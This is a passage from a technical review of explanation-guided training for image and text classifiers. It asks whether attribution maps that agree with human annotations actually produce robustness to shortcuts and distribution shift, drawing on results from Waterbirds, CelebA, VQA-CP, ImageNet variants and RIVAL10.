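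None of this measures OOD accuracy, which can be low even in a network that resists attacks well. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a test on new data. Using photographs from the THINGS database, 91 people had to learn a category, such as metallic objects, from examples. Another 82 people learned which images earned larger rewards. Simple linear models then learned the same tasks from the features of 86 networks, one image at a time.

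On average, harmonised networks were more accurate on these tasks than the same designs with ordinary training. Their features had become more useful for unfamiliar images and labels, which gives the causal claim some support. But like Bang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, the tasks required learning a new rule, so they don't show whether the original ImageNet classifier would stay accurate under a distribution shift.

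The harmonised networks were not consistently better at predicting people's choices. Across networks, click-map agreement correlated negatively (−0.48) with the ability to predict human choices. Demircan and colleagues suggest that matching people pixel by pixel may conflict with matching how they understand a whole image. So even as a measure of resemblance to humans, an agreement score captures only where people look for evidence. Networks that rely on the same parts of an image may still generalise from them differently than people do.

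## Experiments that train models to agree with people

Harmonised networks gave the causal claim some support, because their features became more useful for unfamiliar tasks after training on click maps. Studies that measure OOD accuracy directly often find that training with annotations improves it. But the methods that raise agreement most aren't the ones that raise OOD accuracy most, and some networks have improved just as much with annotations that were random or nearly meaningless.

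### Two ways to use annotations in training

Most explanation-guided training adds a term to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}}\big(a(f,x,y),\,H\big)$$

Here $a(f,x,y)$ is the attribution map for image $x$ with label $y$, $H$ is the reference annotation, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}}$ measures how much $a$ and $H$ disagree. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes disagreement relative to wrong answers. Ross and colleagues' penalty is the case where $a$ is the input gradient and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}}$ is its squared size on the features marked irrelevant. Training has to differentiate the attribution map, so researchers usually choose gradients or Grad-CAM for $a$.

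The other approach uses the annotation to alter the training images. For example, one can blank out everything except the annotated object and train the model to classify what remains. The extra term is then an ordinary classification loss on the altered image and doesn't use an attribution map.

Agreement scores are an independent check on models trained with altered images, but not on models trained with an attribution penalty. The penalty acts on the same quantity that the score measures, so the score may rise because the model relies on different features or because only its attribution maps have changed. Altering the images changes the evidence that the model can learn from, without training the maps directly.

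### Four objectives and three shortcuts

Dembinsky and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same data. They pasted garments from Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes) onto CIFAR-10 photographs at random sizes, angles and positions, and used each garment's outline as the reference annotation.

They then planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the upper-left corner, a type of background that went with the garment, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the shifted test set they assigned shortcuts at random, so only 10% matched. They trained a ResNet18, a convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

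The four training objectives came from VisFIS. In the formulas below, $x_H$ is the image with only the object visible, $x_{\setminus H}$ is the image with the object covered, and the attributions $a_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1.

| Objective | Term added to the loss | Acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Classification loss of $f(x_H)$ against the label | Training images |
| Uncertainty | Distance of $f(x_{\setminus H})$ from equal probabilities for all classes | Training images |
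| Invariance | $\sum_{i\notin H} a_i$ | Attributions |
| Alignment | $1-\cos(a,H)$ | Attributions |

The invariance term equals 1 minus the share of attribution inside the mask, so this objective trains directly on an agreement score. Both attribution objectives used input gradients.

Invariance and alignment raised the share of attribution inside the mask by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy under the shift by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, with smaller gains in agreement. Uncertainty rarely improved accuracy and had no consistent effect on agreement. The pattern was similar for the transformer, which was more accurate to begin with and had less room to improve.

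A separate test of reliance supports the accuracy results. Dembinsky and colleagues showed each network either the object alone or the shortcut alone and measured its accuracy. Sufficiency produced the most consistent shift in reliance from the shortcut to the object. Invariance and alignment had smaller, less consistent effects. Uncertainty sometimes reduced accuracy on the shortcut alone, but it often reduced accuracy on the object alone as well, so it didn't clearly shift reliance to the object.

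Faithfulness did not closely track any of the other measures. An attribution scored high on faithfulness if removing its highest-ranked features affected the output sooner and more strongly than removing its lowest-ranked ones. When the background matched the label in 95% of training images, sufficiency made the ResNet18 more accurate under the shift and more reliant on the object, but faithfulness fell for all six attribution methods tested.

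Agreement can exaggerate an improvement, as it did for one ResNet18 that Dembinsky and colleagues trained on all four objectives at once, with coloured squares that matched the label 95% of the time. Its accuracy under the shift rose, it relied more on the object, and its maps agreed much better with the outline. But faithfulness fell across the attribution methods. The researchers think training moved the maps towards the object further than it moved the network's behaviour, so the maps understated how much the network still depended on other parts of the image.

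### Why the type of shortcut matters

Sufficiency worked best for coloured squares and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the label. Blanking out everything except the garment removes both shortcuts and leaves the useful evidence intact.

A colour cast also tints the garment, so the shortcut remains in the object-only images. An attribution penalty can't rule it out, because a network can detect the tint from the garment's own pixels and still have perfect agreement. Gains were smaller and less consistent for colour with every objective. Invariance and alignment were more competitive with sufficiency here, mainly because sufficiency did worse.

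The gains also depended on the strength of the shortcut. They were small when the shortcut was weak, and none of the objectives made a noteworthy difference when the training data had no shortcut. This fits the idea that guidance corrects a particular mistake rather than improving robustness in general. A team that doesn't know whether its data contain a strong shortcut therefore can't assume guidance will help.

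### Choosing models on shifted data

For each objective and dataset, Dembinsky and colleagues tried five values of $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 1 and reported results for the one with the highest accuracy on data with randomly assigned shortcuts. Someone deploying a model usually has no such data and would have to choose $\lambda$ by ID accuracy, which favors networks that use the shortcut. Several of the gains under the shift came with lower ID accuracy, so this method could easily have discarded the more robust networks.

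Choosing $\lambda$ on the test data also inflates the gains. If $\lambda$ made no difference and chance alone gave the five results a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would still be about 1.2 points above their average. Selection could therefore explain much of the 1.6-point gain from constraining attributions, but it would be a poor explanation for a gain of 4.8 points. The comparison between objectives is more reliable because every objective had the same advantage.

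The selection rule may have had the opposite effect on agreement, because the $\lambda$ that is best for accuracy may not be best for agreement. When Dembinsky and colleagues selected networks by agreement instead, agreement rose more consistently. Invariance and alignment were still the strongest objectives for agreement.

### When random annotations help as much

Adding a loss term for agreement with people may improve accuracy under a shift only because it stops the network from fitting its training data too closely. Training with random annotations in place of human ones controls for this. If the gain remains, the information in the human annotations can't be responsible for it.

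*Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) applies this control to visual question answering. It examines HINT and SCR, two methods that make a network's answers more sensitive to the image regions people consider relevant. In the main benchmark, VQA-CPv2, the frequency of each answer for a given type of question differs between training and test. Without either method, the UpDn network answered 84.0% of training questions correctly but only 40.1% of test questions. The published test accuracy with HINT was 46.7%.

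The experiment replaced the human importance scores with random numbers between 0 and 1. Both methods did about as well as before, even when the random numbers changed every epoch (one pass through the training data). In that version, the network had no stable set of regions to learn from, so the gain couldn't have come from relying on the regions that people chose.

A plausible explanation is that UpDn had learned to guess the usual answer to each type of question, and that almost anything that disrupts this guessing helps once the usual answers change. On VQAv2, a related benchmark without this shift, UpDn was 64.4% accurate and HINT's published accuracy was 63.4%, which is consistent with this explanation.

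*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) replies that such tests use poor annotations. Researchers often count a detected object as relevant if its box overlaps the annotated box with an IoU above 0.5, even if it is a different object. On GQA, this gives an average of 5.4 relevant objects per question, while matching objects by what they are gives 2.6, so more than half of the objects counted as relevant are not. Object detectors also often miss or mislabel the object a question is about, and then no training method can teach the network to use it.

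If half of the human annotations are wrong, it is less surprising that random ones do nearly as well. The random control still shows that agreement didn't cause HINT's gain, but it doesn't show how much accurate annotations could help. Ying and colleagues had accurate annotations for their computer-generated scenes, where the full VisFIS method did worse with random annotations than ordinary training did. With the sufficiency objective alone, however, randomly chosen objects gave a gain of 2.3 points, compared with 4.1 for human-chosen objects, so part of the 4.1-point gain didn't depend on what people had marked.

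### Penalising gradients around each image

Ross and colleagues' penalty controls the gradient only at the training images, and it may be much larger a short distance away. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this with a method they call R4, which penalises the largest gradient found anywhere near the image:

$$\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|\,m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\,\big\|$$

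The mask $m$ is 1 for features marked irrelevant and 0 for the rest, $\odot$ multiplies element by element, and $\xi$ is a change to the irrelevant features. If the maximum is $\delta$, changing those features by a distance of up to $\varepsilon$ can't change the output by more than $\delta\varepsilon$. R4 therefore limits the model's behavior as well as its maps. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by sampling random changes, searching for bad ones, or calculating an upper bound.

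The table shows worst-group accuracy for the upper-bound version. Decoy DERM is a set of skin images with planted coloured patches. ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions, and about half of the benign cases have real coloured patches beside the lesion. The plant data are microscope images of leaves, and networks tend to rely on the background in these images.

| Data | Ordinary training | Ross and colleagues' penalty | R4 |
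|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4% | 85.4% | 94.7% |
| Decoy DERM | 48.4% | 68.3% | 78.1% |
| ISIC | 51.7% | 63.0% | 71.5% |
| Plants | 52.5% | 64.8% | 82.3% |

These gains are large, including on two datasets with natural shortcuts. On film reviews with a planted name that gave away the label, the version of R4 that searches for bad changes raised worst-group accuracy from 0.1% to 83.0%. The older penalty's results vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 21 points on the plant dataset. On ISIC, it also cut average accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues found that the penalty had made that network insensitive to the lesion as well as to the patches.

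An experiment on the two decoy image datasets tested how much the annotations mattered by corrupting the masks. Enlarging the masks until they covered core features reduced worst-group accuracy the most. Moving them also reduced it, especially on Decoy DERM, where the masks are large, while shrinking them made little difference. So the position of the mask mattered here, unlike in the experiments with HINT and SCR.

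This is good evidence that accurate annotations can improve robustness, but it doesn't show that agreement is the cause. IBP-Ex, which Ghitu and colleagues used for comparison, directly limits how much the output changes when the irrelevant features change, without using attributions. Its worst-group accuracy was higher than the older gradient penalty's on ISIC (69.6%) and the plants (72.4%), and only slightly lower on the two decoy datasets. Making a network ignore a shortcut should raise both its agreement score and its worst-group accuracy, so the two can rise together even if neither causes the other.

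The masks also contain more information than a typical reference annotation. On ISIC, they exist only for benign images with patches, and they mark the patches. Someone had already found the shortcut, so the experiment doesn't show that masks outlining the lesions would have worked as well.

### Learned masks and greyscale masks

Human masks are expensive, so Hong and colleagues developed ALIGN, which trains a second network to draw them. The classifier learns to match its Grad-CAM maps to the masks. Meanwhile, the second network looks for a mask $M$ that minimises

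$$\big[f_y(x\odot M)-f_y(x\odot(1-M))-1\big]^2,$$

where $f_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The term is small when the classifier is confident about the part inside the mask and not about the rest. Further penalties keep the masks small and smooth.

This formula does not account for what people consider relevant. If a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag, a mask that covered only the tag would score very well. Four volunteers compared ALIGN's masks with those from general-purpose segmentation software, and preferred ALIGN's in 149 cases and the software's in 115. This suggests that the learned masks were reasonable, but not clearly close to human annotations.

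Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN on VLCS, four collections of photographs with the same five classes. They trained on one collection and tested on each of the others. ALIGN was the most accurate of five methods in 8 of the 12 combinations, and its largest gain over ordinary training was 6.6 points. But it did worse than ordinary training in the other four, and average accuracy rose only from 64.6% to 65.9%.

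The results were weaker on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations. ALIGN had the highest accuracy in 1 of 12 combinations. Average accuracy rose from 31.1% to 31.8%, but it would have fallen without one combination that went from 18.8% to 43.0%. Average AUC rose more, from 47.6% to 53.3%.

Hong and colleagues compared the learned masks with other masks only on ID accuracy. They replaced the learned masks with masks from segmentation software, and then with greyscale copies of the images, in which brighter pixels count as more relevant. The greyscale masks gave higher accuracy than the segmentation masks on all four VLCS collections. So outlining the object better did not make the model more accurate, at least on ID data.

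*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the greyscale image as its standard target for attribution. For a photograph of a black cat on snow, this target would push attribution towards the snow. The method combined this target with training against adversarial attacks and with mixup, which adds blends of training images. Its average accuracy over the 12 VLCS combinations was 65.9%, compared with 61.5% for ordinary training, and it had the best average rank of the six methods compared. Agreement with people can hardly explain this gain, most of which may have come from the other parts of the method.

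Chen and colleagues also found that better masks can help a lot. They trained on Caltech101, changed one part of the method at a time, and averaged the test results over the other three collections.

| Target mask | Attribution method | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale image with heavy noise | Grad-CAM | 38.4% |
| Greyscale image | Grad-CAM | 41.3% |
| Greyscale image | SmoothGrad | 45.1% |
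| Human-labelled mask | Grad-CAM | 47.5% |

The 41.3% and 47.5% results differ only in the mask, so they support the view that human annotations contain useful information. But changing only the attribution method gave 3.8 points, more than half of the 6.2 points from human masks. The experiment also used only one of the four training collections, and repeating it with the other three would show whether the 6.2-point advantage is typical.

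### Object parts as the target

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) reports some of the most favourable results for large pretrained networks. A language model lists visible features of each class, such as the beak and wings of a bird, and segmentation software locates them in each image. Fine-tuning uses only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. The loss rewards attribution to the listed features and penalises attribution elsewhere. A further term reinforces the network's own predictions, which helps it stay accurate.

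The tests included ImageNet-A (natural photographs that ordinary networks get wrong), ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and places), ImageNet-R (art and cartoons) and ImageNet-Sketch (drawings). The table gives the average change in accuracy across four networks, in percentage points.

| Test set | Classes used in fine-tuning | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation (ID) | +0.38 | +0.35 |
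| ImageNet-A | +7.31 | +7.98 |
| ObjectNet | +6.06 | +6.49 |
| ImageNet-R | +4.45 | +2.52 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +2.38 | +0.83 |

The gains for classes outside the fine-tuning set show that the networks learned more than where to look for a few hundred familiar objects. Agreement also rose in all four networks, from an average IoU of 60–63% before fine-tuning to 68–74% afterwards. The smaller gains on drawings make sense because drawings often have little background to mislead a network.

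Still, the details don't fit the simple explanation that agreement produces robustness. Elisha and colleagues removed parts of the loss one at a time for ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, and measured its accuracy on ImageNet-A.

| Training of ViT-B | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.1% |
| Full method | 24.1% |
| Without the reward for attribution on the listed features | 24.1% |
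| Without the penalty for attribution elsewhere | 19.1% |
| Without reinforcing the network's own predictions | 18.0% |

The penalty on the background produced most of the gain. The reward for attribution on the right features added nothing on this test set, but it helped on ImageNet-R. The last row is the most relevant to the causal claim. Elisha and colleagues report that without the term removed in that row, the maps come to resemble the object's outline closely but accuracy falls. Without it, ViT-B kept less than a quarter of the gain on ImageNet-A, and its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell below its starting point.

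The change in agreement didn't predict the size of the improvement well either. ViT-B's IoU rose by about 5 points and the other networks' by 10 to 12, yet ViT-B had the largest gain on ImageNet-A, about 8.2 points compared with 6.8 to 8.1 for the others. Four networks are too few to establish a trend, but the evidence that agreement caused the gains would be more convincing if the networks with larger increases in agreement had also gained more.

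Elisha and colleagues tried ground-truth outlines of whole objects, which gave 24.1% on ImageNet-A in a separate comparison where the listed features gave 26.1%. They did not test random masks. A useful control would be to give each training image the mask from a different image. This would preserve the masks' usual size and their tendency to be near the centre, and remove only the information about where the object in that image is.

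The fine-tuned ViT-B gets about 48% on ImageNet-R in the main comparison but about 37% in the comparison of masks, so comparisons of accuracy within one experiment are more reliable than comparisons across experiments.

### Highlighted words in text

*ER-Test* (2022) uses two tasks and six datasets to evaluate language models trained to match the words people highlighted when explaining an answer. It covers three kinds of shift: datasets the model wasn't trained on, contrast sets (examples with small edits that typically change the right answer), and functional tests, which check a specific ability such as handling negation.

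Training models to match the highlights had little effect on ID performance but sometimes gave large OOD gains, so the annotations would have seemed almost useless if only ID performance had been measured. Highlighting words takes time, but the OOD gains didn't require annotations for every training example.

Two things could explain why so few annotations are needed. A model might learn from a few examples what sort of word matters and apply this to the rest. Or the penalty might help by disrupting the patterns the model otherwise relies on, regardless of which words are highlighted, as seems to have happened with HINT. Comparing models trained with and without highlights can't distinguish between these explanations. That would require training on the same number of randomly highlighted words and measuring how much of the OOD gain remains.

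### When agreement becomes the target

Dembinsky and colleagues relate their results to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. An agreement score reflects both reliance on core features and attribution error, so training can lower the loss by changing either one.

A simple calculation shows the effect on diagnosis. Suppose that reliance on core features varies among ordinary models with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that attribution error is independent of it and has a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between the score and actual reliance is then

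$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2+5^2}}\approx 0.89.$$

Suppose researchers then train all the models to raise the score, and this inflates some models' maps much more than others'. If the standard deviation of the error grows to 20 points while the variation in reliance stays the same, the correlation falls to $10/\sqrt{10^2+20^2}\approx 0.45$. The scores are then much less useful for telling which models rely on the right features, even though every model's score may have improved.

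Something like this may have happened in Dembinsky and colleagues' networks. The researchers trained them on input gradients, and agreement rose most reliably for input gradients and two closely related methods, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. It rose less, and less consistently, for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which rely on altered images. If the networks had reduced their use of the background as much as the gradients suggested, the change should have shown up with these methods too. But they work with fairly large patches or regions, so they may have missed part of it.

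A model's attributions can change while its behaviour stays nearly the same. If a model was trained to produce a high agreement score, that score is weak evidence of robustness, so an auditor needs to know how the model was trained before interpreting it. Recomputing the score using an attribution method not used in training is a useful check.

Behavioural metrics lose value in the same way, since a network trained for sufficiency has already been trained to classify objects on blank backgrounds. Accuracy with randomly assigned shortcuts is better evidence because none of the four objectives used it in training, but Dembinsky and colleagues did use it to choose $\lambda$. A second shifted test set, held out until all choices were made, would give a cleaner estimate of the gain.

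## Spurious-feature benchmarks and worst-group accuracy

Waterbirds and CelebA hair colour are standard tests of whether image classifiers rely on shortcuts. Each image has a label for the shortcut as well as for the class, so researchers can measure worst-group accuracy. In the most direct comparison on Waterbirds, the model with the highest agreement score also had the highest worst-group accuracy, but the score poorly predicted the other models' worst-group accuracy. A low score also doesn't show how hard a failure is to repair, and on both benchmarks retraining a single layer often repairs it.

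### Birds, backgrounds and hair

The Waterbirds images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of forests, lakes or the sea. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) gives the size of each group.

| | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
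|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 |
| Test images | 2,255 | 2,255 | 642 | 642 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images and wrong on every bird against an unusual background. Real networks use both the bird and the background. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Petryk and colleagues trained had an average accuracy of 86.9% across the four groups and an accuracy of 73.1% on the worst group, which is usually waterbirds on land. When they used Waterbirds-100%, a harder version in which every training bird has its usual background, average accuracy fell to 69.8% and worst-group accuracy to 34.3%.

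The CelebA hair colour task is to decide whether a celebrity is blond, and the spurious feature is gender. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues report in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* that 94% of the images labelled blond show women, so blond men are rare. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy can be even wider than on Waterbirds. Of the 78 networks they trained on CelebA, the best had a worst-group accuracy of 51% and an average accuracy above 95%.

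Agreement scores suit Waterbirds much better than CelebA. A mask of the pasted bird separates the core feature from the shortcut almost perfectly. Gender, by contrast, is visible all over the face and also in the length and style of the hair. A model could judge gender from the hairstyle and still have all its attribution inside a mask of the hair. (The CelebA smile models were an easier case, because the mouth and the hair are in different places.)

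Attribution on the face is also hard to interpret. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, examined a network that classified hair as blond or brown and found features that responded to faces instead of hair. The images that activated these features most differed in skin colour from those that activated them least. A map that highlights the face therefore doesn't show whether the model is relying on gender, skin colour or something else. Petryk and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only when the bias and the relevant features occupy different pixels.

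### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds with weaker and stronger correlations between bird type and background. They tested each network on ordinary test images and on the same birds on a plain grey background.

| Training birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
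|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

A network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds scored 95.5% on the grey images. So the network with 38.4% worst-group accuracy had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as the others, but the background outweighed the bird in its predictions. Behavioural sufficiency (accuracy on the relevant features alone) would not have revealed this failure, because all three networks score about equally well on grey backgrounds.

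Kirichenko and colleagues repair such a network by treating it as two parts. The feature extractor $e$ turns an image into a list of numbers (2,048 of them in a ResNet-50), and the last layer weights these features to produce a score for each class. The repair has four steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, then discard the last layer.
2. Take held-out images, with equal numbers from every group, and compute $e(x)$ for each. The smallest validation group in Waterbirds has 133 images, so a balanced set has at most 532.
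3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from these features. Do this ten times on different balanced subsets and average the weights.
4. Use the averaged weights as the new last layer.

The background doesn't predict the label in a balanced set, so giving weight to background features no longer improves the fit, although the features themselves don't change.

Izmailov and colleagues used this procedure to find out why group-robust training works. Group DRO, the best-known method, minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. If it produces better features than training on the average loss, its advantage should remain after the last layers of both networks are retrained. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after retraining and includes two text tasks. In MultiNLI, negation words are a shortcut for predicting that two sentences contradict each other,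 and in CivilComments, mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are a shortcut for predicting toxicity.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, before | Ordinary training, after | Group DRO, before | Group DRO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| CelebA hair colour | 44% | 89% | 91% | 91% |
| MultiNLI | 67% | 73% | 74% | 73% |
| CivilComments | 61% | 79% | 80% | 77% |

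Group DRO's 47-point lead on CelebA shrinks to 2 points, and its lead on Waterbirds disappears. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group-robust training helps mainly by giving better weights to features that ordinary training also learns.

### Why agreement doesn't show how repairable a model is

An agreement score depends on the last layer as well as the features, because attribution methods explain the network's output. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the output is roughly the sum of a contribution from the bird and one from the background. A simplified version is

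$$f = w_B B + w_G G,$$

where $B$ is the evidence the feature extractor gets from the bird, $G$ is the evidence it gets from the background, and the last layer sets the weights. If attribution is proportional to the weights, agreement is $w_B/(w_B+w_G)$. Weights of 1 and 3 give an agreement of 0.25. Retraining might change the weights to 3 and 0, which would raise agreement to 1 without changing $B$ or $G$.

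The repaired network will be accurate in the rare groups if $B$ identifies birds well, but if $B$ is barely better than chance, the network will do badly on every background. Both networks could have an agreement of 0.25 before the repair, so an engineer can't tell from the score whether to retrain one layer or start again with different data.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images made of two halves. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as a shortcut. The bottom half, which determined the label, was another digit, a garment, or a photograph of a car or truck. When the top half perfectly predicted the label in training, all the networks relied on it and had 0% worst-group accuracy. A faithful attribution map would highlight the top half in every case, so its agreement with the bottom half would be near zero. But training a new last layer gave high worst-group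 accuracy for the digits and garments, though not for the photographs, whose features are much harder to learn.

In-distribution accuracy better predicts whether retraining will work. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, varying the architecture and pretraining. On both datasets, average accuracy before retraining predicted worst-group accuracy after retraining almost perfectly.

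Waterbirds probably makes the repair look easier than it usually is, since much of what the model needs comes from pretraining. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy with just a new last layer, and training the rest of the network on Waterbirds raised this only to 92.9%. A ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds from scratch reached only 56% after retraining. Pretraining made much less difference on CelebA.

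Attributions can still help when computed for individual features instead of the output. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) used integrated gradients to measure how much each feature in a pretrained ResNet-50 depended on the bird and how much on the background. They kept the 100 features most specific to the bird and trained a last layer on them with the ordinary, biased Waterbirds images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.2% to 67.7%. Training on all the features with balanced backgrounds gave about 82.9%, so selecting features by attribution achieved about a third of the gain from balancing the backgrounds.

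The same selection helped a second network, RegNetY, but made DINOv2 worse. DINOv2 is a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. Darbinyan and colleagues think its individual features mix information about birds and backgrounds, which would mean that removing a feature removes some of both.

### Agreement and worst-group accuracy in the same models

Petryk and colleagues measured both quantities on Waterbirds. Their training method, GALS, uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, to find the part of each image that matches a phrase such as "a photo of a bird", so nobody has to draw masks. Much like Ross and colleagues' method, GALS then penalises input gradients outside that part.

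The experiment compared GALS with ordinary training and two alternatives. Class weighting gives more weight to the less common class. An attention branch network learns a map of where the useful features are, without guidance from people or CLIP. The agreement score is the pointing game, which uses a mask of the bird as the reference annotation. The attributions come from RISE, which covers random parts of an image and records how the output changes.

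| Dataset | Training | Agreement | Worst-group accuracy | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-95% | Ordinary | 60.0% | 73.1% | |
| | Class weighting | 59.4% | 73.7% | Little change in either |
| | Attention branch | 51.7% | 65.0% | Both lower |
| | GALS | 69.4% | 76.5% | Both higher |
| Waterbirds-100% | Ordinary | 46.5% | 34.3% | |
| | Class weighting | 26.3% | 34.8% | Only agreement is lower |
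| | Attention branch | 26.0% | 41.6% | Agreement lower, accuracy higher |
| | GALS | 59.3% | 56.7% | Both higher |

On the standard Waterbirds-95%, agreement correlates strongly with worst-group accuracy (0.93). On Waterbirds-100%, the correlation is 0.66, but only because of GALS; among the other three methods it is negative. Class weighting lowered agreement by 20 points without affecting worst-group accuracy, and the attention branch lowered it just as much while worst-group accuracy rose by 7 points. The accuracies are averages of ten runs, and the 7-point rise is more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real. Petryk and colleagues don't report how much the agreement scores vary between runs.

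The pointing game may partly explain this result. A network with 34% worst-group accuracy already relies heavily on the background, and its highest-attribution pixel could move off the bird without much change in how much the network relies on the bird relative to the background.

Models with similar agreement scores can also differ in worst-group accuracy. GALS on Waterbirds-100% has 59% agreement and 57% worst-group accuracy, while ordinary training on the standard version of Waterbirds has 60% agreement and 73% worst-group accuracy.

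Petryk and colleagues found a similar mismatch in photographs of people classified by apparent gender. GALS and the attention branch had nearly the same agreement, 62.6% and 62.7%, but GALS classified 74.2% of women correctly, compared with 68.8% for the attention branch. Class weighting had the lowest agreement, 49.8%, but was slightly more accurate on women than ordinary training, whose agreement was 57.8%. The spurious features in these photographs include surroundings and objects that appear more often with one gender, so a mask of the person should have excluded many of them.

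GALS is evidence that attribution penalties can improve worst-group accuracy, although its tuning may have given it an advantage. Petryk and colleagues chose its settings by accuracy on a validation set in which each class is split about equally between land and water backgrounds. Someone with only biased data couldn't have tuned the method this way.

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used a stricter version of Waterbirds-100%, in which the validation images have the same perfect correlation as the training images. They report that guidance with a small number of bounding boxes improved generalisation to birds on unusual backgrounds. One of their training losses is the negative of their main agreement score, the share of positive attribution inside the box, so accuracy on unusual backgrounds is more informative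 than that score.

This loss has a practical advantage over older losses that push attribution to be uniform inside the annotation. A box around a bird includes some background, and a uniform target would reward the network for using it. Maximising the share of attribution inside the box lets the network rely on whichever pixels in the box are most useful.

### Adding noise to the object or the background

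One can change part of an image and measure the effect on accuracy, rather than estimate what the model relies on. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, did this on ImageNet, which has too many images for people to mark every shortcut by hand. They started with a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, because its features are easier for people to interpret. For each of 232 classes, they took the five features that contributed most to the class score. Workers looked at the five images that activated each feature most, with heatmaps of the relevant regions, and judged whether the feature was part of the object. They classed 160 of the 1,160 features as spurious.

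The heatmaps then served as masks on many more images. Given a mask $m$ with values from 0 to 1, Singla and Feizi added random noise $z$ to the masked region,

$$x' = x+\sigma\,(z\odot m),$$

and measured how far accuracy fell for various networks. The class "drake" (a male duck) shows how much this can reveal. A standard ResNet-50 was 95.4% accurate on it. Noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, cost at most 4.6 points, while noise on a spurious region, such as the water, cost at least 41.5. Across classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones.

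Singla and Feizi chose noise over blacking out regions because black patches look unlike anything in the training data. But noise could destroy a fine texture while leaving a large, uniform patch of colour recognisable, so a small drop doesn't prove that the model ignores a region. The method also needs a region to corrupt, and Singla and Feizi note that it may miss signals such as gender or race.

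### When saliency and measured sensitivity disagree

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, compared this kind of test directly with agreement scores. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with a hand-drawn mask of each object. They added noise to the object or to the background and recorded accuracy in each case, $a_{fg}$ and $a_{bg}$. Some networks tolerate noise better than others wherever it is, so they divided the difference by the largest one possible at that network's average accuracy $\bar a$:

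$$\text{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean the network depends more on the object. A network that is 60% accurate with noise on the object and 80% accurate with noise on the background averages 70%, so its RFS is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33.

All the networks were more than 90% accurate on clean images, and their Grad-CAM maps overlapped the object masks to a similar degree, but their RFS varied widely. ResNets trained against adversarial attacks had the lowest RFS, which Moayeri and colleagues found somewhat surprising because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to greater vulnerability to attacks.

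Moayeri and colleagues tried five ways of scoring the overlap, and none consistently separated the models. The adversarially trained ResNets had high agreement, although they were the most sensitive to the background. They were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, which supports the noise test over the saliency maps.

Agreement was more useful for finding problems within a single model. Moayeri and colleagues ranked images by how much more saliency fell on the object than on the background. The lowest-ranked images showed that networks were using water to recognise ships, and twigs and branches to recognise birds. Ships and birds were also the classes with low foreground sensitivity in many models. Comparing images within one network avoids the architectural differences that affect Grad-CAM maps.

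### Sorting real images by their shortcuts

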